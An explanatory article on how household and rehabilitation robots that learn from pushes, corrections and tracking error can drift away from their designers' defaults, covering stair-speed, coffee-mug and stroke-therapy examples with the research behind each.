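# How a household robot's learned behaviour can override its designed defaults

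## What a default is and how household robots learn from people

Household robots do physical chores such as vacuuming, carrying laundry or fetching a mug. Their designers decide much of their default behaviour in advance, including how fast they move, which tasks they refuse, when they stop and how much help they give. Some of these robots also learn from the people they live with, who push them, steer them by remote control, praise them or tell them what to do differently. What a robot learns this way can override its defaults, sometimes as its designers hoped and sometimes without anyone choosing it.

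An imaginary household robot carries laundry along an upstairs landing. Its designers make it slow to 0.2 metres per second within a metre and a half of the staircase and let it travel at 0.8 metres per second elsewhere. The family finds the slow speed maddening. The father shoves the robot from behind most mornings, the daughter tells it to hurry up, and occasionally someone drives it across with the controller. The robot uses all of this as evidence about how it should move. Six weeks later, it crosses the landing at full speed without being pushed.

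### Defaults, overrides and settings

A default is how the designers intended the robot to behave before it learned anything from its users. On the landing, for example, the default is to go slowly near the stairs. An override is a lasting change in which learning causes the robot to stop following a default in a situation the designers meant that default to cover.

That definition excludes several cases. A shove that doubles the robot's speed for two seconds doesn't count, because the change doesn't last. Speeding caused by a faulty wheel sensor doesn't count, because the robot has misjudged its speed rather than learned to go faster. Hurrying along the downstairs hall doesn't count either, because the stair default never applied there.

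It also leaves out changes that somebody chose. Suppose the robot's app has a slider for speed near stairs and the mother moves it to 0.4. She knows what she changed and can move it back, so this is a setting. Suppose instead the designers let the robot settle anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on the household. A robot that drifts up to 0.3 is then doing what they intended. Real products mix defaults and settings. The American-Norwegian company 1X makes a humanoid home robot called NEO and blocks it from cooking at first, which is a default. Owners can also mark rooms the robot may not enter, which is a setting. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* points out that a robot shut out of the bathroom will not clean it either.

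Researchers make similar distinctions under different names. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of robots that tailor themselves to their users, sorts changes in behaviour by who starts them, how they come about and how far they reach. Customisation is a change the user specifies, such as picking a voice, and it lasts until the user revisits it. Adaptation is the robot's response to its surroundings, such as speaking more quietly in a quiet room, and it needs no record of any particular person. In personalisation, the robot infers what a specific person is like and keeps updating that estimate in a stored user model. The mother's slider is customisation, and slowing further on a wet floor would be adaptation. Turning six weeks of shoves into a stored estimate of how fast this family likes things done is personalisation. This is the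 most likely source of an override, because the change builds up without anyone approving it.

Andriella and colleagues rightly treat the three terms as regions on a continuum, since a robot can lose a default without modelling its user. A controller with no user model can still end up moving the robot fast near the stairs if it adjusts its parameters slightly after every shove and keeps the changes.

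Settings alone can't cover everything a household robot does, mostly because there would be too many of them. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five older adults about 74 to 85 household tasks each. To write their preferences down as explicit rules, the participants would have needed an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 scenarios. One factory configuration would not have suited them all either, since their average pairwise agreement was 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One participant never wanted the robot to operate the stove because of the fire hazard, while another, who disliked cooking, welcomed its help with pouring oil into a pan. Five people are a small sample, but they disagreed enough to show why designers want robots that learn.

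### Where a default is stored

A policy is the function that chooses the robot's action in each situation. Designers must build a default into the policy or the system around it. Its location determines which kind of learning can affect it and whether an engineer can find it afterwards.

| Where it is stored | The stair default in that form | How learning could displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller parameters: numbers in the low-level program that drives the motors | A speed limit of 0.2 m/s near the staircase | Each shove raises the limit slightly |
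| Objective weights: numbers that set how heavily each aspect of a task counts | A large penalty on speed near an edge | The penalty shrinks until saving time outweighs it |
| Priority order of behaviours | "Keep clear of the edge" stands above "finish the delivery" | The two change places |
| Policy weights: the numbers inside a neural network | A tendency to slow down, picked up from training examples | New examples of fast crossings wear it away |
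| Written memory | A note that reads "go slowly on the landing" | A later note reads "this family likes quick deliveries" |

A speed limit is easy to find. Objective weights are less direct, as a small calculation shows. Let the robot choose the speed $v$ that makes one metre of landing cheapest, where the cost is

$$\frac{w_t}{v} + w_s v^2.$$

The weight $w_t$ penalizes time, and the weight $w_s$ penalizes moving fast near the edge. The speed with the lowest total penalty is $v = (w_t / 2w_s)^{1/3}$. With $w_t = 1$ and $w_s = 62.5$, this is 0.2 metres per second, although 0.2 appears nowhere in the program. If learning cuts $w_s$ to an eighth of its value, the robot doubles its speed at every staircase where the same weight applies.

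Policy weights are even harder to read, and they now hold some behaviour that engineers used to write as code. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a neural network for balance and whole-body movement that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained the network on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and on practice in simulation. An engineer can search code for a speed limit, but the practical way to learn whether a robot controlled by a network slows near stairs is to send it towards stairs many times and measure its speed.

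Written memory is the easiest of the five to read and delete, but its weakness is vagueness. If a stored sentence calls for quick deliveries and doesn't mention landings, the robot's language model has to decide whether it applies to landings too.

### How people teach

A correction is anything a person does to change what the robot is doing. In a takeover, the person replaces the robot's action with their own, for example by driving it with a controller. In a nudge, the robot carries out a mix of its own action and the person's. People also teach robots without correcting them, by demonstrating a chore from start to finish or by praising a result.

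These channels carry different amounts of information. A push has a strength, a direction and a moment, but the father's shove could mean that the robot should go faster here, that it should go faster everywhere, or that it is in the way. A takeover supplies a whole stretch of movement, but the driver may have gone fast on the landing only because they were late for work. Demonstrations need not involve the robot at all. Sunday, which is developing a home robot named Memo, has shipped thousands of sensor gloves to people who wear them while doing chores at home, and Memo learns from the recordings. Praise and blame reach the robot as a reward, a number it learns to increase, and the robot has to work out which of its recent actions led to it.

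Unlike the other methods, speech lets a person state the limits of a preference. One participant told Patel and Chernova that the robot could put away pots and pans, but not make a racket while the participant slept. The researchers' system, TAACo, stores such a remark as a task, a preferred response, a condition and, if the person gives one, a reason. The four possible responses are to do the task now, do it later, remind the user to do it, or leave it alone. TAACo then rates new tasks on broad concepts such as fragility or mundaneness. It starts with a factory set of concepts and adds more from each user's explanations. With 40 pieces of feedback, it predicted people's preferences 16% more accurately than GPT-4 and 54% more accurately than a rule-based system.

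A shove doesn't indicate when or where the correction should apply, so the learning rule has to fill that in, and many overrides begin at this step. If the rule generalises from "faster at this spot, this morning" to "faster", the robot also overrides its stair default, even though nobody in the family mentioned stairs.

People also teach without meaning to. Andriella and colleagues count explicit feedback as one of four kinds of input to a personalised robot. The others are stable traits, such as a person's language; everyday behaviour, from a passing smile to a daily routine; and measures of how the person is doing at a task. For example, a family that always steps around the slow robot on the landing gives it data even if they have no opinion to express.

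### Replacing, blending and ranking

Once the robot has learned something, its designers have to decide how the learned part and the default share control.

Under replacement, the learned part chooses the action and the designed rule is no longer used. Fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model on a smaller set of data, works this way because it replaces old weights with new ones. The robot then keeps its stair default only to the extent that the training preserves it.

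Under weighted blending, both sides contribute. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, built a clear example for a robot looking for lost things. Their policy, PerSim, ranks the rooms of a home by mixing two sets of probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{resident}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{population}}$$

Here $p_{\text{population}}$ reflects where people in general keep the object, and $p_{\text{resident}}$ is a prediction for this resident. The weight $\alpha$ depends on how fixed the object's place tends to be, which 200 adults rated from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). At a rating $\rho$ of 4.3 or more, $\alpha$ is 0 and the robot uses only $p_{\text{population}}$. At 3.8 or less, $\alpha$ is 1 and it uses only $p_{\text{resident}}$. In between, $\alpha = (4.3 - \rho)/0.5$, so an object rated 4.05 gets an even mix. The robot uses $p_{\text{population}}$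 for a toothbrush, $p_{\text{resident}}$ for a phone charger, and a mix of the two for a mug.

The robot's prediction for the resident is a guess based on five personality scores, not on observing the resident. Li and colleagues had the same 200 adults complete a short personality questionnaire and say where they usually keep 15 objects. They used the answers to tune a language model that generated two weeks of object movements in simulated homes, then trained a predictor on those movements. Andriella and colleagues warn that systems with little data about a person tend to fall back on stereotypes, and a guess from personality scores could do the same.

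The personality-based prediction helped for objects without a fixed place, where habits vary, raising the share of correct first-choice rooms from 47.8% to 61.0%. It made no real difference for objects with a fixed place, such as toothbrushes (78.4% against 78.0%). In simulated searches, blending it with population habits cut the estimated effort by 7.8% compared with population habits alone, but using the personality-based prediction for everything cut it by 7.3%, so blending added little. Human judges who did not know which prediction was which still preferred the population-based one more often for both kinds of object. Excluding ties, the personality-based one won 36.3% of comparisons for objects without a fixed place and 28.4% for objects with one.

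PerSim fully protects a default only when $\alpha$ is 0, because then nothing about the resident can change the order in which the robot searches the rooms. At any higher value, a strong enough learned preference can change that order. If the population figures favour the kitchen over the bedroom by 70 to 30 and the resident's favour the bedroom by 90 to 10, an even mix sends the robot to the bedroom first. At worst, the robot makes a wasted trip. If the same even mix were applied to speeds on the landing, 0.2 from the designers and 0.8 from the family, the robot would cross at 0.5, two and a half times the speed its designers intended.

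Ranking the learned behaviour and the default avoids a compromise between them, because one always takes priority. Patel and Chernova give priority to the learned behaviour. In one arrangement, the robot's general policy proposes a task and TAACo acts as a filter that decides whether the robot carries it out; in the other, the user's preferences constrain the policy while it plans. The filter can block a task but not propose one, so it is unlikely to override a refusal built into the general policy. It can still override a default of being helpful if it learns from a few irritable remarks to block too many tasks. Designers can instead give priority to the default, for example with a safety layer that limits speed near stairs whatever the policy has learned.

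### Home robots in late 2026

The home robots that sell in large numbers are still vacuum cleaners. Dreame, a Chinese manufacturer, shipped 1.5 million vacuums in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. Robots with arms are much further from routine use. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a task-by-task assessment from earlier in the year, placed laundry folding and tidying closest to real deployment and cooking furthest.

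Figure tested Helix 2.5, which it presented in September, in 30 unfamiliar homes on three chores: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* reports 237 successes in 420 attempts.

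None of that involved learning from the residents. Gulf News notes that Figure used a fixed version of the system for each chore and did not adjust it from house to house. Robots like these learn a great deal from strangers before delivery. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which more than 44,000 people a week contribute video of their own tasks. Sunday follows a similar plan with its gloves. The company intends Memo to work on arrival, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it would place the robot with 50 households in late 2026.

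After delivery, household robots learn mostly through remote operators. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen and take out the* describes how Tau Robotics sends humanoid cleaners to homes in San Francisco, where its technicians supervise them and step in when they get stuck. The company trains its AI on the video the robots record. 1X's NEO comes closer to learning from its owner. When a reporter tried it in October 2025, a person was controlling every task remotely, according to Fortune (2025). 1X now promises basic autonomy on delivery, with more skills to follow. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it through a virtual-reality headset, or use a headset to guide it themselves. SMARTmania reports that the robot should then need less help with similar work, and that each session with an employee also improves NEO's underlying model.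 Owners may decline to share their data, but if they agree, lessons in one home can change how NEO behaves in others.

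## A robot arm that changes its goal when it is pushed

The most direct way to correct a robot arm is to push it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, worked out how a robot could learn from that push while still doing the task. In their main example, an arm carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm carries the mug higher than the person likes, so the person pushes the arm down.

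### Yielding to a push and learning from it

Robots that work close to people usually respond to a push through impedance control, which makes the arm behave as though a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its planned path. The motor command at each moment is

$$u_r = K(q_r - q) + B(\dot{q}_r - \dot{q}),$$

where $q$ is the position of the arm's joints, $q_r$ is the position in the plan, and the dotted symbols are the matching velocities. The stiffness $K$ and damping $B$ set how firmly the arm resists. When the person pushes the mug down, the arm gives way. When they let go, it returns to its planned path, and they have to push again on the next delivery. Impedance control alone therefore can't produce an override.

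Losey and colleagues keep the impedance controller but let the push change the plan. They reason that someone who pushes the arm probably thinks it is pursuing the wrong objective. The robot's objective assigns weights to features, which are measurable aspects of a path, such as how close the mug stays to the table or how upright it is. The robot takes the path $\xi$ with the highest score $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ lists the weights. A higher weight makes the robot seek more of a feature, whereas on the landing the weights multiplied penalties.

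### From a push to a new plan

The algorithm repeats six steps for as long as the task lasts.

1. **Planned path.** The robot finds the highest-scoring path from start to goal under its current weights, and the impedance controller follows it.
2. **Push.** The person pushes, and the robot registers the force as torques on its joints.
3. **Inferred preferred path.** A push happens at one moment, but the robot needs a whole path to learn from. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeps both ends fixed and spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring points. It treats the result as the path the person would have preferred.
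4. **Comparison of features.** The robot adds up each feature along the planned path and along the preferred path, then subtracts one total from the other.
5. **Weight update.** If the preferred path has more of a feature, the weight on that feature goes up. If it has less, the weight goes down.
6. **New plan.** The robot plans again with the new weights, and the arm follows the new path.

The fifth step is a single line of arithmetic:

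$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + \alpha \times (\text{features of the preferred path} - \text{features of the planned path})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from each push.

This rule is an approximation, because the robot couldn't update a probability for every possible set of weights fast enough while someone was pushing. In a simplified simulation, where the full calculation was feasible, the approximation did only slightly worse. Its normalised regret, a measure of how far the robot fell short of the best possible behaviour, was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the full calculation.

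A robot could also adopt the bent path as its new plan without learning weights. Losey and colleagues simulated this with an arm that kept carrying coffee over a laptop. Each push fixed only the nearby stretch of path, so the simulated person had to keep pushing. The robot that learned weights went around the laptop by itself after four pushes. Learned weights also apply in other places, so a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will move closer to a second table too.

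The designers' default enters this algorithm only as the starting weights, $\theta^0$. The derivation does appear to protect them. It looks for the weights that best explain all the pushes so far, minus a penalty for moving away from $\theta^0$:

$$\sum_{\text{pushes}} \theta \cdot \Delta\Phi \;-\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \theta^0 \rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the feature difference from one push. But the solution is $\theta^0 + \alpha \sum \Delta\Phi$. Each push adds to the sum while the penalty keeps the same strength, so the penalty does no more than set the step size. Between pushes, the weights stay where they are. The rule has no leakage, the term in some learning rules that pulls parameters back towards a chosen value.

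### Five pushes and a tilted mug

Suppose the robot keeps the cup upright by default, so it starts with a weight of 1.0 on "cup upright" and 0 on "close to the table". The person wants the cup lower and is happy with its angle, but it is hard to push a seven-jointed arm down without twisting it. Each push therefore raises the weight on "close to the table" by 0.4 and accidentally lowers the weight on "cup upright" by 0.2.

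With $\alpha = 0.5$, a push adds $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ to the first weight and takes $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ from the second.

| Pushes so far | Weight on "close to the table" | Weight on "cup upright" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0 |

After five pushes, the robot has learned what the person wanted and lost half of its preference for an upright cup. Real pushes would probably shrink as the planned path came closer to the tabletop, so the weights would change less steadily than the numbers in the table suggest. But the rule has no lower limit for the weights, so an eleventh identical push would make the second weight negative, and the robot would start to prefer tilted cups.

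Whether anyone notices depends on which paths the arm can take. For example, it might have three to choose from, each scored from 0 to 1 on the two features.

| Path | Close to the table | Cup upright | Total at the start | Total after five pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and level | 0.2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 0.7 |
| Lower and nearly level | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Lowest, with a tilted wrist | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **1.1** |

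The robot starts by choosing the high path and ends up choosing the lowest one, which spills coffee. If the lowest path were blocked, the robot would choose the middle one and seem to have learned perfectly. Nobody would notice the weakened default until a tilted path became available.

In Losey and colleagues' experiments, every task began with weights the researchers had chosen, so a mistake like this lasted for one delivery at most. It would override the designed default if a household robot saved its final weights and started the next delivery with them. Engineers could undo the change by restoring $\theta^0$, but that would also erase what the family meant to teach. If they can tell that the change to the "cup upright" weight was the accident, they can restore only that weight and keep the rest.

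### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues' own remedy is to assume that a person means to change only one feature with each push. They scale all features to be equally sensitive, so the robot can take the feature that changed most as the intended one and update only that.

In the coffee example, 0.4 is larger than 0.2, so each push updates the weight on "close to the table" and leaves the weight on "cup upright" unchanged. After five pushes, both weights are 1.0. The three paths then score 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3, and the robot takes the second path, which is lower and nearly level. The person can still change the cup's angle with a later push if that push changes the angle most.

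The researchers first tried the one-at-a-time rule on a simulated person who wanted the mug lower but tended to pull the arm towards their own body by accident. With the original all-at-once rule, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned. The one-at-a-time rule reduced this to 3.56. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules gave the same result.

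The one-at-a-time rule fails when the accidental change is bigger than the intended one. If a clumsy push lowers the mug by 0.4 but tilts it by 0.5, the robot cuts the weight on "cup upright" by 0.25 and learns nothing about the table. With the all-at-once rule, the robot would at least have learned the intended lesson about the table, along with the wrong one about tilt. The one-at-a-time rule also discards information when someone deliberately lowers and straightens the mug in one movement.

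Both rules also treat each push as a separate event, so they can misread a person who needs several pushes to make one correction. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, had two arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong place. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezed or stretched the bag and the next restored its shape. A robot that interpreted each push separately inferred from the first one that the bag's shape didn't matter. With nine participants and three candidate objectives, it picked the right objective 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. Using only the final path gave 53%, and interpreting the pushes as a sequence gave 82%.

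### Tests with people

Losey and colleagues ran two studies with a seven-jointed Kinova arm. The first compared a version that learned from pushes with one that used plain impedance control. Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, used both versions in a balanced order. The robot began each task with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. Participants saw the desired path beforehand and tried to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with each version, and every delivery took 15 seconds.

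With the learning robot, participants pushed with less total force and for less time, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also rated it much higher on most items in a survey that used a seven-point scale.

| Survey measure | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correcting | 1.25 | 5.10 |
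| The robot collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference was not significant (p = 0.82). One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". People could therefore see that the robot had learned something but were no better at predicting what it would do, which would make an accidental change harder to notice.

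The first study could not test for such accidents because the robot had only one adjustable weight in each task. The second study tested for them by having twelve people, eleven with technical backgrounds, use both the all-at-once rule and the one-at-a-time rule. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and its angle were wrong.

When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule ended with weights closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less accurately than the all-at-once rule did (p < 0.001). One plausible reason is that some pushes changed the angle most, so the robot did not use them to learn about height. The height-only case most resembles a household default, since one behaviour needs to change and another should stay as it is.

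Across the two tasks, the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction for the angle and the height (p < 0.0001 for each). Participants also reported less need to undo mistakes with this rule (p < 0.01), but they knew which rule they were using and how it worked, which may have influenced their answers. People did not push significantly longer or harder with one rule than with the other.

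The researchers could count wrong updates because they had chosen the correct weights. Nobody can supply the correct weights in a home, so engineers would have to look for indirect signs of wrong updates, such as a weight that keeps moving away from its starting value while the family is correcting something else, or a series of pushes that reverses an earlier one.

### Pushes that no known feature explains

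Both rules assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose the robot tracks the mug's distance from the table but has no feature for its angle. The person twists the mug upright, and the movement also happens to raise or lower it. The robot can change only its weight for distance, so it changes how close to the table it tries to keep the mug. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can make the arm's path oscillate as the robot learns weights that correspond to nothing the person wants. The "hypothesis space" of the title is the set of objectives the robot can represent, and it is misspecified when the person's real objective isn't in it.

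Their solution is for the robot to estimate how well its known features explain each push. It compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. Someone who wants the mug lower will push more or less straight down, so little of their effort goes to waste. Someone who is twisting the mug upright spends most of their effort on something that barely affects its height. The robot's confidence in the correction is

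$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2\right)},$$

where $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest equivalent, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets the cost of effort. If the actual push has a squared effort of 10 and the gentlest equivalent has 9, the difference is 1. If the gentlest equivalent has only 3, the difference is 7 and the confidence is one-seventh as high.

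The robot then converts this confidence into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which reflects how likely it is that a known feature explains the push, and scales the update by it:

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + \alpha\, p\, (\text{features of the preferred path} - \text{features of the planned path})$$

When $p$ is 1, the rule is the same as the original. When $p$ is 0.1, a push that would have moved a weight by 0.2 moves it by 0.02. When $p$ is 0, the robot still yields to the push but learns nothing from it. The method estimates $p$ separately for each feature, because people often change more than one by accident.

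Bobu and colleagues tested the confidence estimate by having 12 people correct an arm that was not learning. They calculated what the robot's confidence would have been with different sets of known features. It was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017).

Another 12 people then taught a learning arm four tasks, and the robot's model included the relevant feature in only two of them. When the feature was missing, the confidence-based rule kept the robot's behaviour closer to the desired path than the ordinary rule did (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). When the feature was included, the two rules performed about equally well. Participants saw no significant difference between the rules in how well the robot completed the tasks. This makes sense because ignoring a push meant to correct the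 cup's angle protects the other weights but doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

The method can also produce wrong conclusions with high confidence. In a related experiment with full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which was in its model, and the robot wrongly inferred that they cared about the laptop. It made the opposite error when people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, but the mathematically ideal path lowers it immediately, so the robot treated sensible demonstrations as poor ones. It identified the right feature only after combining all 12 people's demonstrations. A family whose robot used this method might have to repeat a reasonable correction before it took effect.

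*StROL* (Mehta and colleagues, 2023) changes the learning rule differently, by adding a term that is trained before the robot meets its user. This term makes the weights settle on plausible values even when pushes are noisy or biased. The designer has to specify in advance which weights are plausible and how people are likely to push. Designers can use these choices to build in a default, but it would make it harder for a family with unusual but reasonable wishes to teach the robot what they want.

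### Timing, words and edits to the scene

The methods so far learn from where and how hard a person pushes, but when the person steps in is also informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised an arm putting blocks into coloured holes. For each possible goal, their model estimates how likely a person would be to step in at the moment they did. It combines this with where the person grasped the arm and which way they first moved it.

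For corrections made before the last tenth of the robot's path, timing and movement together identified the intended goal better than either did alone. When the researchers included later corrections, the combination did worse than movement alone. Timing added nothing when the robot already knew where the person had let go, so it is most useful early in a push, before the robot has seen much of it. The group's earlier work found that people sometimes make unnecessary corrections when a robot seems competent. Under Losey and colleagues' rule, those pushes would change the weights too.

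A follow-up by Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses the robot's behaviour both before and after the intervention. The method assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in. It also assumes that the corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned, but not necessarily ideal. The second assumption is a safer way to interpret a clumsy push, although it doesn't separate the part the person meant from the part they didn't. On 876 corrections from the same group of 120 people, the combined method inferred the goal well and was also good at predicting when someone would intervene. It worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not trained on. The researchers tested both timing methods on recorded data and have not yet used either to control a robot.

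Words can settle some of the ambiguity of a push. In a manipulation test in *QuickLAP* (2025), learning from pushes alone left an average squared error of 0.102 in the robot's weights, and adding a spoken remark cut it to 0.044. Updating the weights from the remark alone did equally well (0.043), though the language model that interpreted the remark also received a description of the push. Language can also change the list of features itself. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) responds to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding the laptop to its list as something to avoid, extending the rule to other electronics, and removing a bowl that no longer matters. If the system wrongly removed "cup upright", it would eliminate that default in one step, whereas a bad push only weakens it.

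*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes an extended-reality system in which the robot replays the same movement while the person moves virtual objects until the movement becomes acceptable. If the person slides the laptop out of the way, nothing else changes, so the correction must be about the laptop. The cup's angle stays the same, so this kind of correction can't weaken "cup upright" by accident. It also can't teach the robot to hold the cup upright, so people would still need to push the arm to correct its speed or posture.

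The researchers tested the idea on a scene where a cup stood next to a laptop and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When they corrected the robot's movement, all of their models learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, the model with built-in measurements of the distance between the robot's hand and each object came close to the right answer, while two more flexible models learned to avoid too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues made all of these corrections themselves, so it is still unclear whether people at home would think to move the laptop when they could just push the arm.

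## A therapy robot that takes over the patient's work

People usually push a robot arm to correct it, but a robot can also learn from what a person stops doing. *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) describes an arm robot built to give each person recovering from a stroke only the help they needed. With a standard learning rule, the robot ended up carrying nearly the whole weight of the patient's arm, even for patients who could lift much of it themselves.

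Pneu-WREX is a therapy device rather than a household robot. Its lightweight, air-powered frame attaches to the forearm with a cuff, and patients used it in research sessions while sitting in front of a screen. But a household robot also needs a default for how much to help. For example, one that supports a resident's elbow as they get out of an armchair could lift slightly harder each week while the resident uses their legs slightly less.

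### Why the designers wanted minimal help

Helping a patient move a weak arm stretches the muscles, allows more practice in the same time and keeps the patient motivated. One stroke patient asked researchers, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) quotes that remark and also explains the drawback of helping. Researchers think effort is essential for relearning a movement, and people tend to make less effort when a machine will do the work. In one study, people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when they walked in a stiff gait-training robot than when therapists supported them by hand.

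Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer call this drop in effort "slacking" and suggest a robot that encourages it could reduce a patient's recovery. They present this as a hypothesis because few clinical trials had compared ways of controlling therapy robots.

The gait-training robot did not adapt to its users, so people can slack even when the robot learns nothing. An adaptive controller, which changes its own parameters while it runs, can make slacking worse. If it can't distinguish weakness from slacking, it increases its help in both cases.

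### A learning rule driven by error

Adaptive controllers usually learn from tracking error, the gap between where something is and where it should be. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots that could cope with very different flying conditions. One early method, the MIT rule of 1958, changes a parameter $\theta$ at the rate

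$$\dot{\theta} = -k\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta},$$

where $e$ is the tracking error and $k$ sets the speed of learning. If the error is positive and a higher $\theta$ would shrink it, $\theta$ goes up. If the error is zero, $\theta$ stays where it is.

Pneu-WREX's controller combines two forces. One comes from impedance control, which pulls the hand towards a moving target like a soft spring. The spring's effective stiffness is 109 newtons per metre, and lifting a relaxed arm takes about 40 newtons, so the spring alone would leave the hand 37 centimetres too low. A much stiffer spring would fix that, but it would also drag the arm rigidly and leave the patient little to do.

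The second force comes from a learned map of the patient's weakness. Wolbrecht and colleagues spread 120 points through the space around the patient, 10 centimetres apart. Each point has three parameters, 360 in all, which represent the force the patient can't supply there in each direction. The robot blends the values from the points nearest the hand, so it can help more with a high reach than with a low one.

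For one direction at one place, the standard learning law amounts to

$$\dot{F} = g\,e,$$

where $F$ is the learned force and $g$ is the learning rate. The robot lifts harder for as long as the hand is too low. Nothing in this law represents the designers' wish for minimal help. The only trace of that default is the starting value of zero, which the robot leaves behind as soon as the hand sags.

Wolbrecht and colleagues added a forgetting term, which is a form of leakage:

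$$\dot{F} = g\,e - \frac{F}{\tau}.$$

The time constant $\tau$ sets how slowly the force fades. When the hand is on target, the first term is zero and the robot gradually lifts less. The force keeps falling until the hand sags enough for the two terms to balance, so the robot is always testing whether the patient could do more. Forgetting mainly affects the parameters for the hand's current position, so practice at chest height doesn't erase what the robot has learned about reaching overhead.

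The researchers chose the forgetting rate, $1/\tau$, by trial and error. They asked a few pilot participants to stay completely passive and raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring the participant's hand into a target 2.5 centimetres across. They then used a rate of 0.1, at which the robot gradually reduced its help but could still move a passive person's hand to the target.

### Eleven patients, with and without forgetting

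Eleven volunteers tested the robot, all with lasting arm impairments from a stroke at least six months earlier. They steered a cursor by moving their hand and tried to follow a slow target on the screen. In the first experiment, the target visited seven places in an area 55 centimetres wide and 13 centimetres high. All 11 volunteers reached all seven with the robot's help.

The second experiment measured how much of the work the robot did. The target moved back and forth 20 times between two places 30 centimetres apart at chest height. Each patient did the exercise with and without the forgetting term, under two sets of instructions. In one, they followed the target actively from the beginning. In the other, they relaxed and let the robot carry the arm for the first five back-and-forth movements, then joined in.

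| | Without forgetting | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| While the patient relaxes | The robot quickly learns to hold up the arm | The same, with slightly more error |
| When the patient then joins in | The force stays high, whatever the patient's ability | The force falls, and falls further for patients with milder impairments |
| When the patient is active from the start | The force slowly climbs to the level for a relaxed arm | The force settles at a level that depends on the impairment |
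| Support at the end of the active trials | Nearly 100% of the arm's weight | More support for more severe impairments, in roughly a straight line |
| Error at the end of the active trials | Smaller | Larger, but under 2 cm |

The active trials without forgetting are the clearest case of an override. The robot began with no learned force, and the patients had instructions to do the work themselves, yet within 20 back-and-forth movements the robot was supporting almost the whole arm. Resetting its parameters would have helped only briefly, because the same learning law would have raised them again, so the designers had to change the law.

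Forgetting made no significant difference to sideways forces, which were small anyway. The override appeared where there was weight to hold up. Patients also reported feeling in control during training, which Wolbrecht and colleagues attribute to the robot's softness. People may therefore find it hard to feel a soft robot taking on more of the work.

The study did not test whether the extra effort improved recovery, but it shows that a small change in the learning law can determine whether the patient or the robot does the lifting.

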